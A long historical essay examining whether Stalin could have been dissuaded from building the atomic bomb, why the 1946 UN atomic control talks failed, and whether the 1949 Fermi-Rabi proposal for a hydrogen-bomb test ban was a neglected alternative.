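Craig and Radchenko also argue that neither government could accept even a 1 percent chance that the other would cheat, because a secret arsenal would have been so dangerous. If they are right, a Soviet leader other than Stalin would have faced the same problem, as Truman did. Their standard may be too strict as a general rule, since the two countries later signed agreements without perfect verification. But by then both had so many weapons that a few hidden ones would not have decided a war. In 1945, when the Americans had only a handful of bombs and the Soviets had none, a little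 cheating would have mattered much more.

### Was Stalin responding to the Americans?

The strongest reply relies on the same events. Stalin kept the project small until the Americans destroyed Hiroshima, despite all that his spies had sent him. So perhaps he was not already determined to build a bomb whatever it took, and American behavior helped to make him so.

Radchenko himself gives this reply some support in *Did Hiroshima Save Japan From Soviet Occupation?*, where he writes that the implicit threat of the bomb made cooperation ever less likely and that Hiroshima "made the Cold War practically inevitable". One can believe that Stalin was immovable by the autumn of 1945 and also that the Americans had done a good deal to make him so.

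Stalin's allies had given him other reasons for suspicion before Hiroshima. At the end of the war in Europe, American troops entered a part of Germany that the Allies had assigned to the Soviet zone and took away 1,000 tons of uranium oxide. Groves also arranged the bombing of a plant near Berlin because it made uranium metal for the German project. Soviet intelligence knew about both. Stalin could see that his allies were keeping uranium from him as well as the secret of the bomb.

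But the wartime project suggests that American conduct did not create Stalin's interest in the bomb. In September 1942, his State Committee of Defence order *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* gave the Academy of Sciences until April 1943 to report on a uranium bomb or uranium fuel. The Red Army was fighting for Stalingrad at the time, and the Americans had not yet built even an experimental reactor. Soviet agents were already collecting British and American atomic secrets. Stalin had not yet committed to building a bomb, but he clearly did not intend to leave the research to other countries.

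Stalin's reported reaction at Potsdam, that the Soviet project must speed up, also came before Hiroshima. The Nuclear Museum quotes him as saying that the Americans "simply want to raise the price". If he did say something like this, he was reacting to the Americans, but not to their use of the bomb.

American conduct therefore explains the size and speed of the Soviet program much better than it explains why Stalin wanted a bomb at all. Hiroshima affected him in two ways that are hard to separate. It was a political shock, because the Americans had used the bomb without telling him, at a moment that threatened his gains in Asia. It also showed that the bomb worked and was more destructive than Soviet officials had expected. Truman could have reduced the political shock by taking Stalin into his confidence or delaying the attack, but he could not have hidden for long that such a weapon was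 possible.

Byrnes's diplomacy in London and Truman's speeches that October came too late to cause Stalin's decision, but they could have made him less willing to reconsider it. One October digest by TASS (1945) described the American dispute over whether to keep the bomb secret or place it under international control. Another TASS (1945) digest, kept in Stalin's files, covered the American refusal to share technical information. Stalin could have learned from these digests that some Americans wanted an agreement but that their government was not offering him one.

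Another argument for an early approach is that in September 1945 the Soviet crash program was three weeks old and had no reliable source of uranium. An agreement then would have required Stalin to give up only a plan, whereas a few years later he would have had to dismantle an industry that employed hundreds of thousands of people. If he was ever going to accept a limit, he would probably have found it easiest in those first weeks. But he also had no bomb then, and the American one was fresh in his mind.

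### What the Soviet files cannot show

The United States made Stalin no serious offer on atomic control in 1945, so no known document records him considering one. Holloway says the two governments never discussed the substance of the question between Hiroshima and the opening of the United Nations talks in June 1946. Historians who say Stalin would have refused an offer have to infer it from his orders to scientists and his instructions to diplomats.

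Even a complete set of files might not show whether Stalin considered an alternative before he signed the August decree. Pechatnov points out that the revealing cables of autumn 1945 exist only because Stalin was on vacation and Molotov was in London for part of the time. When both men were in the Kremlin they talked in person, and normally nobody wrote down what they said. Stalin issued the decree from Moscow, so if he discussed an alternative with Beria or Molotov first, there may be no record of it.

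Stalin later received a hint of American interest. Dekanozov (1946), in *Cable No. 641, Dekanozov to Cde. Stalin*, reported on November 20, 1946 that the American ambassador had said Truman was interested in the control of nuclear energy. The ambassador asked to see Stalin when he returned from the Black Sea, but did not offer terms. By then the UN talks had been going for five months.

Soviet policy might have changed if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945. That October the foreign press was full of rumors that he was gravely ill, and a Turkish newspaper announced his death, though Pechatnov says he was in fairly good health. Foreign newspapers expected either Molotov or Marshal Zhukov to succeed him, and Molotov seems to have been more willing to bargain than Stalin. In London, Molotov wanted to make a deal if the Americans gave way on either the Balkans or Japan. He also welcomed Byrnes's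 suggestion of a treaty to keep Germany disarmed, which Stalin thought was a trap.

It is much harder to believe that the bomb program would have ended with Stalin's death. Molotov and Beria had run it, Malenkov sat on the Special Committee, and all three had received the August decree in full. They might have talked more freely to the Americans about control, but Beria would have had strong reasons to continue the program, and nothing in the records suggests the others would have tried to stop him.

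## The 1946 negotiations at the United Nations

The twelve-member commission that Byrnes and Molotov had agreed on in Moscow opened in New York on June 14, 1946. For the first time, the American and Soviet governments each had to say what agreement they wanted.

### Three plans

In January, Byrnes had asked Acheson to chair a committee on atomic controls. The other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and McCloy. The committee handed the work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who then ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. Oppenheimer was the only physicist among them, and three of the others were company executives. The consultants spent seven weeks on the problem and toured Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. They had expected only to list alternatives, but they agreed on a plan. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues,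 1946) set out the plan and soon became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

The consultants did not think inspection alone could work while governments kept their own atomic plants. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium, the plants that turned it into bomb material, and the material itself. Inspectors would no longer have to judge what a country meant to do with its plants, because no country could legally have any. The authority would spread its own plants among many countries. A government could still seize the plants on its territory, but everyone would know, and other governments would have plants nearby that they could use to respond. The plan offered protection against a surprise attack but did not claim to make cheating impossible.

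One weak safeguard was that the authority would supply countries with "denatured" material for peaceful use, which supposedly could not fuel a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that this is not technically possible, although people believed at the time that it was. Doubts arose almost at once, and by April 9, according to the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), Groves had called together leading project scientists to consider how much safety denaturing gave.

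Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, but Baruch also wanted to shape it. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the international authority but added fixed penalties for violators and barred countries from using their Security Council veto to escape them. Baruch argued that a government that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, so there would be no time for long debates.

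Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later. *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) is only three pages long because it proposes a ban with no machinery to enforce it. In a second paper, Gromyko suggested a committee to work out controls later.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal, March | Baruch, June 14 | Gromyko, June 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
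| Mines and plants | The authority owns both | The authority manages dangerous plants and owns what they make; control of mines varies with the deposit | Governments keep them |
| Inspection | The authority licenses and inspects peaceful work and looks for hidden mines and plants | Much the same, with guaranteed access for its staff | None in the treaty; a committee would propose controls |
| Stages | Control of ore first, then plants, then weapons research | A charter fixes the stages; information on ore is among the earliest tasks | The ban and the destruction of bombs first, controls afterwards |
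| Penalties | No fixed list; other countries respond to a seizure as they see fit | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for listed crimes | Each country punishes violators under its own laws |
| Veto | No change | No veto over punishment | The veto stays |
| American bombs | Production may continue at first; the end date is left open | Production stops and the bombs go once controls and penalties are working | Destruction within three months of the treaty taking effect |

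Baruch's plan was much harsher than the original on penalties and the veto, and historians often describe it that way overall. But he inherited the early survey of Soviet resources, which Zaidi and Dafoe list among the plan's central elements, from the consultants. They wrote that control of raw materials was "the first job that the Authority must undertake". Their reason was technical, since nobody could rule out secret plants without knowing where the uranium went.

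### What each side would hold after the first stage

The order in which the parties to such a scheme give things up can decide whether they ever join it. Suppose that both governments had signed the American plan in 1946, and that the first stage was a survey of uranium deposits and atomic plants in both countries. At the end of the survey, the position would have been roughly this:

- The United States would have its bombs, its plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and its laboratory at Los Alamos. It would probably have more bombs than when the survey began, because the plan did not require it to stop making them. It would also know where the Soviet Union got its uranium, where its plants were, and about how soon it could build a bomb.
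- The Soviet Union would have no bombs. It would have learned about American ore and some theory that had been secret. In a covering letter, Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped country up to a year of a five-year program. They would have saved Stalin less, since his spies had already sent him so much.

If either side withdrew, the Americans would keep everything they had, along with what the surveyors had learned about the Soviets. The Soviets could go back to building a bomb, but they could not take back that information.

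Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could abandon the process partway through while losing little. The consultants had also noticed this and presented it as reassurance, writing that if the plan broke down during the transition, "we shall be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". Soviet officials could read this too, since the report was on sale for twenty cents.

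The survey results might have been useful in a war, because the Soviet program depended on a few mines and plants that even a small American arsenal could have threatened. Stalin could hardly count on peace lasting until the authority was set up.

Gromyko's proposed sequence had the opposite fault, because the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before any foreign inspector entered a Soviet plant. If the Soviets then found reasons to delay the talks on control, the United States would have given up its main bargaining asset without learning anything about those plants. It could have rebuilt its arsenal with the factories and engineers it still had, but it would first have had to discover that the Soviets were cheating.

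The sociologist Shils, who followed the talks closely, adds in *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission* (1948) that the Soviets never explained what they meant by destroying a bomb. They might have meant exploding it, or removing the uranium or plutonium and scrapping the rest. In the second case, the Americans would have kept the part hardest to make.

The consultants had left the date for ending bomb production to the government, so in principle the Americans could have compromised by stopping when the survey began. This would have kept the gap from widening while Soviet territory was open to the surveyors. It would not have solved the whole problem, because the Americans could have restarted production after the Soviets had given up information they could not take back.

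Henry Wallace criticized the stages in a long letter to Truman on July 23. Other countries, he complained, would have to reveal their uranium and give up military research while the United States kept its technical knowledge until it was satisfied with the controls. He wrote that the Russians held only two cards, American ignorance of how much uranium the Soviet Union had and of how far its scientists had got, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue. Wallace expected the Russians to make a counterproposal for the record and put their real effort into building a bomb. He wanted a single treaty with a definite sequence of events. He also listed American actions that might look threatening from abroad, including the continued production of bombs and the navy's tests that month at Bikini Atoll.

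The letter became public in September. According to Papers Past's *Wallace Again*, a press report from Washington, Wallace thought the United States should seek an accord even though the Soviets might prefer to stall until they had caught up. Truman demanded his resignation on September 20, for reasons that went well beyond atomic policy. According to the editors' notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*, Baruch then told reporters that Wallace's account of the plan was either "misinformation or complete distortion", and Wallace replied that Baruch's inflexible stand had created the impasse.

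Baruch had a point about the text. He said in his speech that the charter should fix the stages in advance or specify how to move between them, so the Americans could not have held back their knowledge for as long as they liked. But Wallace was right about the position the two countries would be in after the first stage, and a charter could not change that, because either government could still walk out.

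The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe the general problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). An arms agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each side is complying, but the same monitoring can reveal where a country's forces are, how strong they are and how to attack them. The two sides can make a deal only if the access one needs is less than the access the other can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. They argue that it is the main reason governments so seldom limit their arms, even when both would save money by doing so.

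In 1946, inspectors would have needed to be free to look almost anywhere, because a single hidden plant could give a country the bomb. Some American scientists suggested a moratorium on all large atomic plants, including peaceful ones, so that there would be no legal material to divert to weapons. Shils pointed out that even this would have required either unrestricted aerial surveys and monitoring of mines, or inspectors free to move through each country's factories.

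The Soviet Union would accept little inspection. Shils wrote that the Soviets saw their closed borders as "one of their most strategic defense weapons". The United States had less to lose from visitors, because it had already published a good deal about its plants and had the bomb. International ownership was a clever attempt to make inspection easier, but it would have brought foreign managers into the Soviet Union as well as foreign inspectors.

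### The talks from June to December

The talks began hopefully. Delegates applauded Baruch's speech, though Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that many privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Gromyko attacked that clause at once but said little about the rest of the plan. Shils concluded that Moscow had not studied it, even though most of it had been in print since March. He thought there was a reasonable basis in those first weeks for a compromise in which the Americans would soften their demand on the veto and the Soviets would accept the main elements of the control system.

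On July 24, Gromyko said his government could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in separate parts". A week later, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, he told a closed meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control. He also denied that the Soviets wanted violators to face only their own courts, and said the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, could impose sanctions.

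The French, Dutch and Australian delegates tried to move the discussion to technical questions. They partly succeeded, and the Soviets joined a unanimous report that control along American lines was technically feasible. But the American delegation kept returning to the veto. In October, when the members discussed a worldwide inventory of uranium and thorium, Gromyko said that each country could do its own.

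Baruch did not want to bargain. Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, quotes him as saying that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it". That autumn he pressed for an early vote, partly because he feared that a Soviet proposal to discuss all armaments together would delay atomic controls and lead to a census of the American stockpile.

Baruch's allies were uneasy. Andrew McNaughton, the Canadian delegate, said that sanctions against a great power would mean war, whether or not it had cast a veto first. China's delegate promised to vote for Baruch's resolutions but suggested that a unanimous decision might be better. Even Alexander Cadogan of Britain, who seldom disagreed with the Americans, wondered whether different wording on the veto might have won everyone's support. The commission adopted its report on December 30 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland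 abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from going further.

### What Molotov and Stalin wrote to each other

In 2020 the Wilson Center published cables that Molotov and Stalin exchanged between October and December 1946, while Molotov was in New York for the General Assembly.

On October 27, Molotov sent Stalin a four-point proposal on general disarmament that put a ban on the military use of atomic energy first. Molotov presented it two days later in a speech that denounced the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. He warned that one side's atomic bombs might be met with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else" from the other.

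The proposal did not mention international control, and the Americans criticized the omission. On November 7 Molotov told Stalin about the criticism and suggested adding a fifth point to establish permanent international control through the Security Council, with special inspection bodies. Stalin approved it on November 9, commenting only that inspection of ordinary armaments should be separate from atomic inspection, because the first would be temporary and the second permanent. He approved a revised version later that month.

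On December 2, Molotov sent Stalin an American draft resolution on disarmament with his proposed changes. Stalin accepted the draft as a basis and told Molotov which phrases to insist on, but advised against adding new clauses because he thought they would fail. On December 14, the General Assembly's First Committee unanimously adopted a resolution that included most of Molotov's wording.

Within six weeks, Stalin had approved permanent control and inspection, and the Soviet Union had voted with the Americans on a text. Someone who believes a deal was available could reasonably cite this. Holloway, who introduced the cables for the Wilson Center, reads them as part of a contest for opinion. He accepts that both men paid careful attention to the Soviet position, but says this does not mean they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin's crash program to build the bomb was more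 than a year old. He also wanted to keep the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly, so it made sense to attack the Baruch Plan while offering an alternative that sounded coherent.

The circumstances support Holloway. On October 12, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov and Beria that its "passive defense" was failing because the Soviet Union seemed to oppose all verification. Sixteen days later, Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. Molotov's fifth point also began as an answer to American criticism. The cables Holloway describes do not discuss what inspectors would be allowed to see or what the Soviet Union might give up in return.

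The Soviet delegates in New York did not seem to know how inspections would work. In March 1947, other members asked Gromyko whether inspectors could search for secret plants and whether the inspectors would come from several countries. He put off the first question, and when they submitted the second in writing, he ruled it out of order. Shils, who had no access to Soviet files, blamed slow and disorganized policymaking. But the cables show that Moscow could settle its wording in a couple of days when it wanted to. It seems more likely that the Soviet government had not yet worked out an inspection system.

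Gromyko was later certain that Stalin would have kept his bomb program, and his opinion deserves more weight than most because he had carried out Stalin's instructions in these talks. But the remark comes from a book that his son published in 2009, and by the time Gromyko made it he had known the outcome for decades. The cables are better evidence because Stalin and Molotov wrote them to each other at the time. They show the two men trying to improve their public position, with no sign that they were preparing a concession, although they don't contain a refusal to give up the bomb.

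### Did Baruch spoil a workable plan?

Critics of Baruch argue that Acheson and Lilienthal gave him a promising scheme and that he made it unacceptable. Herken, whom Zaidi and Dafoe follow closely, describes Baruch's changes as a hardening of the plan. Bernstein blamed Baruch less. In *The Quest for Security* (1974), he concluded that neither government would take the risks that the other required.

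The critics have the stronger argument about the veto. Baruch spent six months on a demand that would have gained the United States almost nothing, for the reason McNaughton gave. Zaidi and Dafoe say the veto probably had no strategic value, because the only real response to a major violation was the threat of war. The dispute gave Gromyko an easy objection that many other delegates shared, and it kept attention away from ownership and inspection, on which the scheme depended.

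It is harder to believe that the Soviets would have accepted the plan without the veto clause, because they also rejected the parts that came from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They refused an international survey of minerals. In February 1947 Gromyko submitted twelve amendments that deleted the ban on the veto but left international management of plants in place, and for about two weeks an agreement looked closer. Then, on March 5, he called international management, the report's central idea, "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and said it would let American capitalists dominate the Soviet economy.

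Moscow might have responded less harshly to the Acheson-Lilienthal report in the spring of 1946, before relations had worsened so much, but nobody in Washington presented it to Stalin privately to find out. Even that report, however, proposed a staged transition to international control that favored the United States, and its international authority would have sent foreigners into Soviet mines and factories.

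Craig and Radchenko see little chance for either plan. According to the review in Times Higher Education, they argue that publicity about Soviet atomic spying had made it "political suicide" for Truman to give up the monopoly on trust. The reviewer calls the Baruch Plan "preordained to fail". The publicity about spying helps explain why the American plan required inspection of Soviet plants before the United States gave up its bombs, an order Stalin had strong reasons to refuse.

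Zaidi and Dafoe go further and say that by the middle of 1946 the American government had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. That seems too sweeping to be true of everyone involved, since Acheson's committee had called the consultants' work "a definitely hopeful approach" only in March. But their broader judgment, that any of several causes was enough to make the talks fail, fits the evidence better than the case against Baruch does. If he had dropped the veto clause, the dispute over foreign management would have remained. If the Americans had given up management as well, they would have had to rely on inspection, and the Soviets had still not said whether inspectors could look for hidden plants.

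The Soviets finally gave a partial answer on June 11, 1947, when they proposed an international commission with its own inspectors. The inspectors would normally visit only the plants that governments declared. They could conduct special investigations if they had grounds for suspicion, but Shils could not see how they would find any without looking elsewhere. Accounting would not have caught everything either, because nobody could measure exactly how much material a plant should produce.

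Shils still thought the majority missed a chance that August. Gromyko had shown some interest in quotas, which would have divided atomic plants among countries by agreement, and he wanted to discuss the points on which the two sides already agreed. The other delegates were tired of his reversals and voted that the Soviet proposals were inadequate. Shils admitted that further discussion would probably have failed, but said the majority should have tried it.

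A draft directive to the Soviet delegation from November 1948, published with the Molotov-Stalin cables, suggests that he was right to expect little. It says that a quota system would be useless without a ban on atomic weapons, and Gromyko had also demanded in June 1946 that a ban come first. But the directive was written fifteen months after the opening Shils described, and the Berlin crisis had begun in between, so it cannot show what Gromyko would have been allowed to offer in August 1947. Gromyko spoke sympathetically of quotas that month, but left them out of the list of controls he gave the British on September 5.

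## The proposals to forgo the hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1952

The United States did very little work on the hydrogen bomb while the United Nations talks were failing. Edward Teller, the physicist who had been its strongest advocate since the war, recalled that only three senior people had worked on it between 1947 and 1949. One spent eight months on it, another spent one month, and Teller spent about two. In August 1949, he put the hydrogen bomb last on his list of subjects for an upcoming weapons meeting at Los Alamos.

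The Soviet atomic test that month changed this. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) describes how quickly pressure for the hydrogen bomb grew. On October 5 Lewis Strauss urged his fellow members of the Atomic Energy Commission to make an effort comparable to the one that had produced the first atomic bomb, and he got his memorandum to Truman through the secretary of the National Security Council. Five days later two Berkeley physicists, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, warned Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, that the Soviets might already be ahead. One of their reasons was that Kapitsa was a leading authority on the light elements. They evidently did not know that he had left the Soviet project almost four years earlier.

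The commission asked its General Advisory Committee, the group of scientists that Oppenheimer chaired, whether the country would use a hydrogen bomb if it had one. It also asked whether one would be worth 2, 5 or 50 existing bombs.

### The advisers' report

Eight of the nine advisers met in Washington from October 28 to 30. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of a huge effort but could not conclude that the country should hold back.

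On the Saturday, Conant flatly opposed the bomb on moral grounds. According to notes in Lilienthal's diary, Fermi thought they had to explore the weapon, and that doing so left open whether anyone should ever use it. Rabi expected the government to go ahead anyway. By Sunday, Fermi and Rabi had both changed their positions.

York wrote *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* soon after the government declassified most of the committee's report in 1974. He stresses how much weapons work the advisers supported. They wanted more uranium and plutonium, more fission weapons for the battlefield, and continued work on the "booster", a fission bomb in which a small amount of fusion fuel makes the explosion more efficient. They also thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years.

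All eight hoped that the country could somehow avoid developing the weapon and opposed an all-out effort to build it, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise.

Six members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment never to produce the hydrogen bomb. Conant, who wrote their statement, argued that using it would mean deciding to slaughter a vast number of civilians, that it "might become a weapon of genocide", and that its dangers outweighed any military advantage. He also saw a chance to set limits on war by example. He argued that an American program would not deter the Soviets from building the bomb, and that the United States could answer an attack with its large stock of atomic bombs.

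Fermi and Rabi condemned the weapon even more strongly, calling it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they made the American commitment depend on what other countries did. They wanted Truman to tell the world that starting such a program was wrong, and to invite other nations to join "a solemn pledge not to proceed". They thought the pledge could work "even without control machinery" because the United States could very probably detect another country's test. Like the majority, they relied on atomic bombs for retaliation if someone cheated.

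Galison and Bernstein point out that the two statements don't fit together well. If atomic bombs were enough to answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb, it is hard to see why the United States would need its own once the Soviets had one. If they weren't enough, the majority's promise was dangerous. Neither group explained this, and the advisers didn't say why they now opposed a weapon whose slow development they had endorsed since early 1947. They had only a weekend, and their report reads more like a shared feeling than a worked-out policy.

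Lee DuBridge, the president of Caltech and one of the six, tried in December to calculate how much the country would lose by forgoing the hydrogen bomb. A hydrogen bomb would release about 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb, but it would destroy only about 100 times the area, because the area destroyed grows as the two-thirds power of the energy. No realistic target was that large, and DuBridge thought thirty atomic bombs could do the same job. Each hydrogen bomb would use the fissionable material of four atomic bombs. It would also need tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, and the reactor time spent making it could have produced material for four more. So each hydrogen bomb would do the work of thirty atomic bombs but take the resources of eight. After allowing for the extra time and effort, DuBridge reckoned that it would destroy only two or three times as much area for the same resources.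 This was a rough calculation about a weapon nobody had yet designed, but it suggests that a country with hundreds of atomic bombs could have waited without becoming defenseless.

### A ban that needed no inspectors

Fermi and Rabi described their proposed pledge in only a few sentences. In his 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books, Bundy spelled out what it could have become, an agreement that neither government would set off a thermonuclear explosion large enough to release debris into the international atmosphere. Such an agreement would have depended on two technical facts that the advisers already knew.

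Nobody could rely on a hydrogen bomb without testing it. Fusion fuel ignites only at hundreds of millions of degrees, and since 1944 physicists at Los Alamos had worried that the fuel would lose heat too fast to get there. The advisers reported that no experiment "short of actual test" would add much to anyone's confidence in a design, and that it might take many tests to find one that worked. Some fission weapons could be used without a test, as the Americans had done with the uranium bomb they dropped on Hiroshima.

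A large test is also very hard to hide. An explosion in the open air throws radioactive fragments of split nuclei high enough for the wind to carry them across borders. In September 1949 an American plane flying over the North Pacific picked up such debris, which is how Washington learned of the Soviet bomb. The fission stage of a hydrogen bomb would leave similar debris, and the blast would be much bigger.

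The United States could check for hydrogen bomb tests just by continuing to fly its planes, a great advantage over the plans of 1946, which depended on access to Soviet mines and plants. The transparency-security trade-off therefore hardly arose. The Soviet Union could also have kept building atomic bombs, which every American plan since 1945 had tried to prevent.

The proposed agreement would have let both countries continue with theory and calculation. Bundy regarded this as a strength, because Teller's supporters would have got some of the research they wanted. The research would also have let each side prepare to break the agreement. But a government that broke it would at first have had only one successful test. York notes that going from a proven prototype to a significant number of weapons usually takes several years, and the other side would have known about the violation from the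 first day.

The ban would have been hardest to draft for small thermonuclear explosions. The advisers themselves wanted to test the booster in 1951, but that test involved fusion, so Bundy's wording, read strictly, would have prohibited it. A looser rule that allowed small amounts of fusion would also have permitted the George test, which the Americans carried out in the same series to show that a thermonuclear reaction could work. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found the design for the real hydrogen bomb during the final calculations for George. The two governments would have had to agree on some limit, perhaps on yield, and then estimate each other's yields from a distance.

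Even a perfect ban on the hydrogen bomb would have left terrible weapons in place. In November 1952 the United States tested a pure fission bomb of 500 kilotons, more than thirty times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. But a ban would probably have kept the United States and the Soviet Union from reaching yields of ten or fifteen megatons, at least while it lasted.

### How the choice reached Truman

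The advisers had agreed to keep their report secret. They delivered it and went home, and other people handled its limited distribution. Rabi later regretted that they had left the lobbying to the other side. Bundy found no record that anyone ever asked Rabi or Fermi to explain their idea further.

On November 9 the five commissioners split three to two against the hydrogen bomb. One of the majority, the physicist Henry Smyth, asked for new negotiations on international control. Truman then gave the question to Lilienthal, who opposed the bomb; Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, who wanted it; and Acheson. Truman's naval aide had suggested that they consult people such as Oppenheimer, Conant and George Kennan, the head of policy planning at the State Department. Instead they got a staff of less independent officials, who mostly kept to the business of their own agencies. None of them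 studied a test ban.

Supporters of the bomb were much more active. McMahon, who called the advisers' report "suicidal", sent Truman a 5,000-word brief. He saw no moral difference between one hydrogen bomb that scorched 1,000 square miles and 143 atomic bombs that scorched the same area, and he recalled that the air raids on Hamburg and Tokyo had each killed more people than the bomb at Hiroshima. He argued that having the weapon would not damage the United States' moral position, provided the country offered to give it up under a just and enforceable system of control.

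The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote on November 23 that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the bomb and the United States not to. In January they answered the advisers in detail. They denied that they intended to destroy large cities as an end in itself, and estimated that finding out whether the weapon would work would cost $100 million to $200 million.

Acheson was the swing vote. He talked to both Oppenheimer and Conant, and heard the majority's hope that the Soviets would follow an American example. Afterwards he asked an assistant, "How can you persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm 'by example'?" The objection was fair, and Oppenheimer never answered it well. But it didn't apply to the Fermi-Rabi proposal, which did not rely on example. Bundy found no evidence that Acheson ever studied that proposal.

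Oppenheimer was the adviser best placed to explain the middle course to Acheson, and he understood it well enough to have done so. But that autumn he warned Kennan that any plan less binding than the American proposal at the United Nations would cause too much argument inside the government to win approval in time. He may have been right, but it meant that he was arguing for a different course.

Truman wanted to decide before the public could join the debate. On November 1 a senator had let slip on television that the government was considering a hydrogen bomb. When the *Washington Post* reported this on November 18, Truman ordered officials and scientific advisers not to discuss it. More stories followed in January, and McMahon told Truman that a member of McMahon's committee was threatening to "sound off on the floor" of Congress unless Truman approved the project. By January 19 Truman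 had read the Joint Chiefs' latest paper and thought it made a lot of sense.

On January 31, 1950 the three men unanimously recommended that Truman go ahead, though Lilienthal signed reluctantly. The meeting lasted seven minutes. Truman interrupted Lilienthal as he was expressing his regret and asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. When everyone nodded, he said that the United States had no choice. He announced the same day that he had told the commission to "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb.

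Some accounts link this decision to Klaus Fuchs, because he had confessed to spying a few days earlier and had known about the early American work on the hydrogen bomb. York claimed that Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal knew about the case when they met Truman. Galison and Bernstein found no evidence for this from the time and a good deal against it, and they conclude that Truman himself learned of the case on February 1. The case mattered more in March, when it helped push Truman to secretly order preparations for production before anyone knew how to build the weapon.

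Officials above the advisers could have learned of the minority's idea from one sentence in the main report, which mentions that some members wanted the commitment to depend on the Soviet response to a proposal. Karl Compton, a physicist who chaired the Pentagon's research board, raised a standard objection to any such pledge when he wrote to Truman on November 9 that it would be foolish to abstain without inspection. Fermi and Rabi's answer was that planes could do the inspecting, but there is no sign that anyone told Truman this.

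### What Bundy claimed

Bundy thought Truman made the right decision on the evidence he had. He accepted the chiefs' two main points, that a Soviet monopoly would be intolerable and that American restraint alone would not prevent one. But he objected that Truman's advisers had given the president only two options, to give up the bomb whatever the Soviets did or to build it as fast as possible. Nobody had proposed asking the Soviets first.

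Bundy admitted that the details of his test ban came from hindsight. But he thought the Fermi-Rabi statement already contained the main idea, and that one more discussion could have produced the rest. Most of his essay is about why that discussion never happened.

He put much of the blame on secrecy. Kennan, who was supposed to advise Acheson on the subject, did not know how many atomic bombs the country had or how powerful they were. Truman's wish to stay ahead of the newspapers also led to a January deadline that applied whether or not the staff had finished studying the question. The advisers were easy to outmaneuver because they respected the secrecy rules.

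His other main explanation was polarization: the participants came to see one another as enemies and let this decide what they thought. Lilienthal distrusted Strauss so much that he did not look for common ground. On October 21 Oppenheimer wrote that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon, but nine days later he signed a statement against developing it at all. Bundy, who later became a friend of Oppenheimer, suspected that disgust with the lobbying of Teller, Lawrence and Strauss had pushed Oppenheimer into a position that was "logically weak and politically unappealing".

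Galison and Bernstein explain Oppenheimer's change of mind differently. Rabi, DuBridge and Oppenheimer himself, among others involved, credited Conant's influence, and Oppenheimer later suggested that he had made a mistake in going along with him. The two historians also object to dividing the scientists into two fixed camps. Fermi, for instance, recommended the hydrogen bomb in 1944, opposed it in late 1945, urged work on it again from 1947, and opposed it again in October 1949. Their explanation of Oppenheimer's reversal seems better than Bundy's because it rests on what the participants remembered, but either would account for the neglect of the middle course. Conant wanted a larger army and less reliance on nuclear weapons, and he did not want to bargain with Stalin.

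Secrecy also does not fully explain why the test ban was overlooked. Once Truman had announced his decision, scientists outside the government could speak freely. On February 3, twelve prominent physicists, including Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf, publicly appealed for a pledge that the United States would not use the hydrogen bomb first. Einstein called for a world government, and the chemist Linus Pauling wanted research on the causes of war. None of the best-known public appeals that winter proposed a test ban. Fermi and Rabi were still under orders to keep quiet, and an open debate that included them might have gone differently. But the idea was evidently not obvious in 1950, even to people who badly wanted an alternative.

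Bundy's claim was that an alternative had gone unexplored, and he wanted to know why the men involved had not even tried. He made clear that he was not saying a better inquiry would surely have led Truman to a test ban, and "still less" that Stalin would promptly have accepted one. Nor did he claim that an accepted ban would have lasted forever, or that a world without hydrogen bombs would have been better in every respect.

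Bundy kept this view in *Danger and Survival*. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, he calls the Fermi-Rabi proposal the "neglected alternative" of 1949 and says that both opponents and supporters of the bomb disregarded it. The book puts more weight on the character of presidents. Bundy wrote that Truman "was not an initiator but a chooser" who seldom looked beyond the advice in front of him. The essay had already argued that a president must understand nuclear questions for himself and that Truman had handed the job to three other men.

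Galison and Bernstein consider Truman's decision "virtually inevitable", given his own inclinations, his respect for Acheson, and his concern about Congress and the public. This does not contradict Bundy, because the decision could have been inevitable for the people who made it, with the options they had, even if nobody examined the test ban. But their judgment does cast doubt on whether a good memorandum from Rabi would have made much difference.

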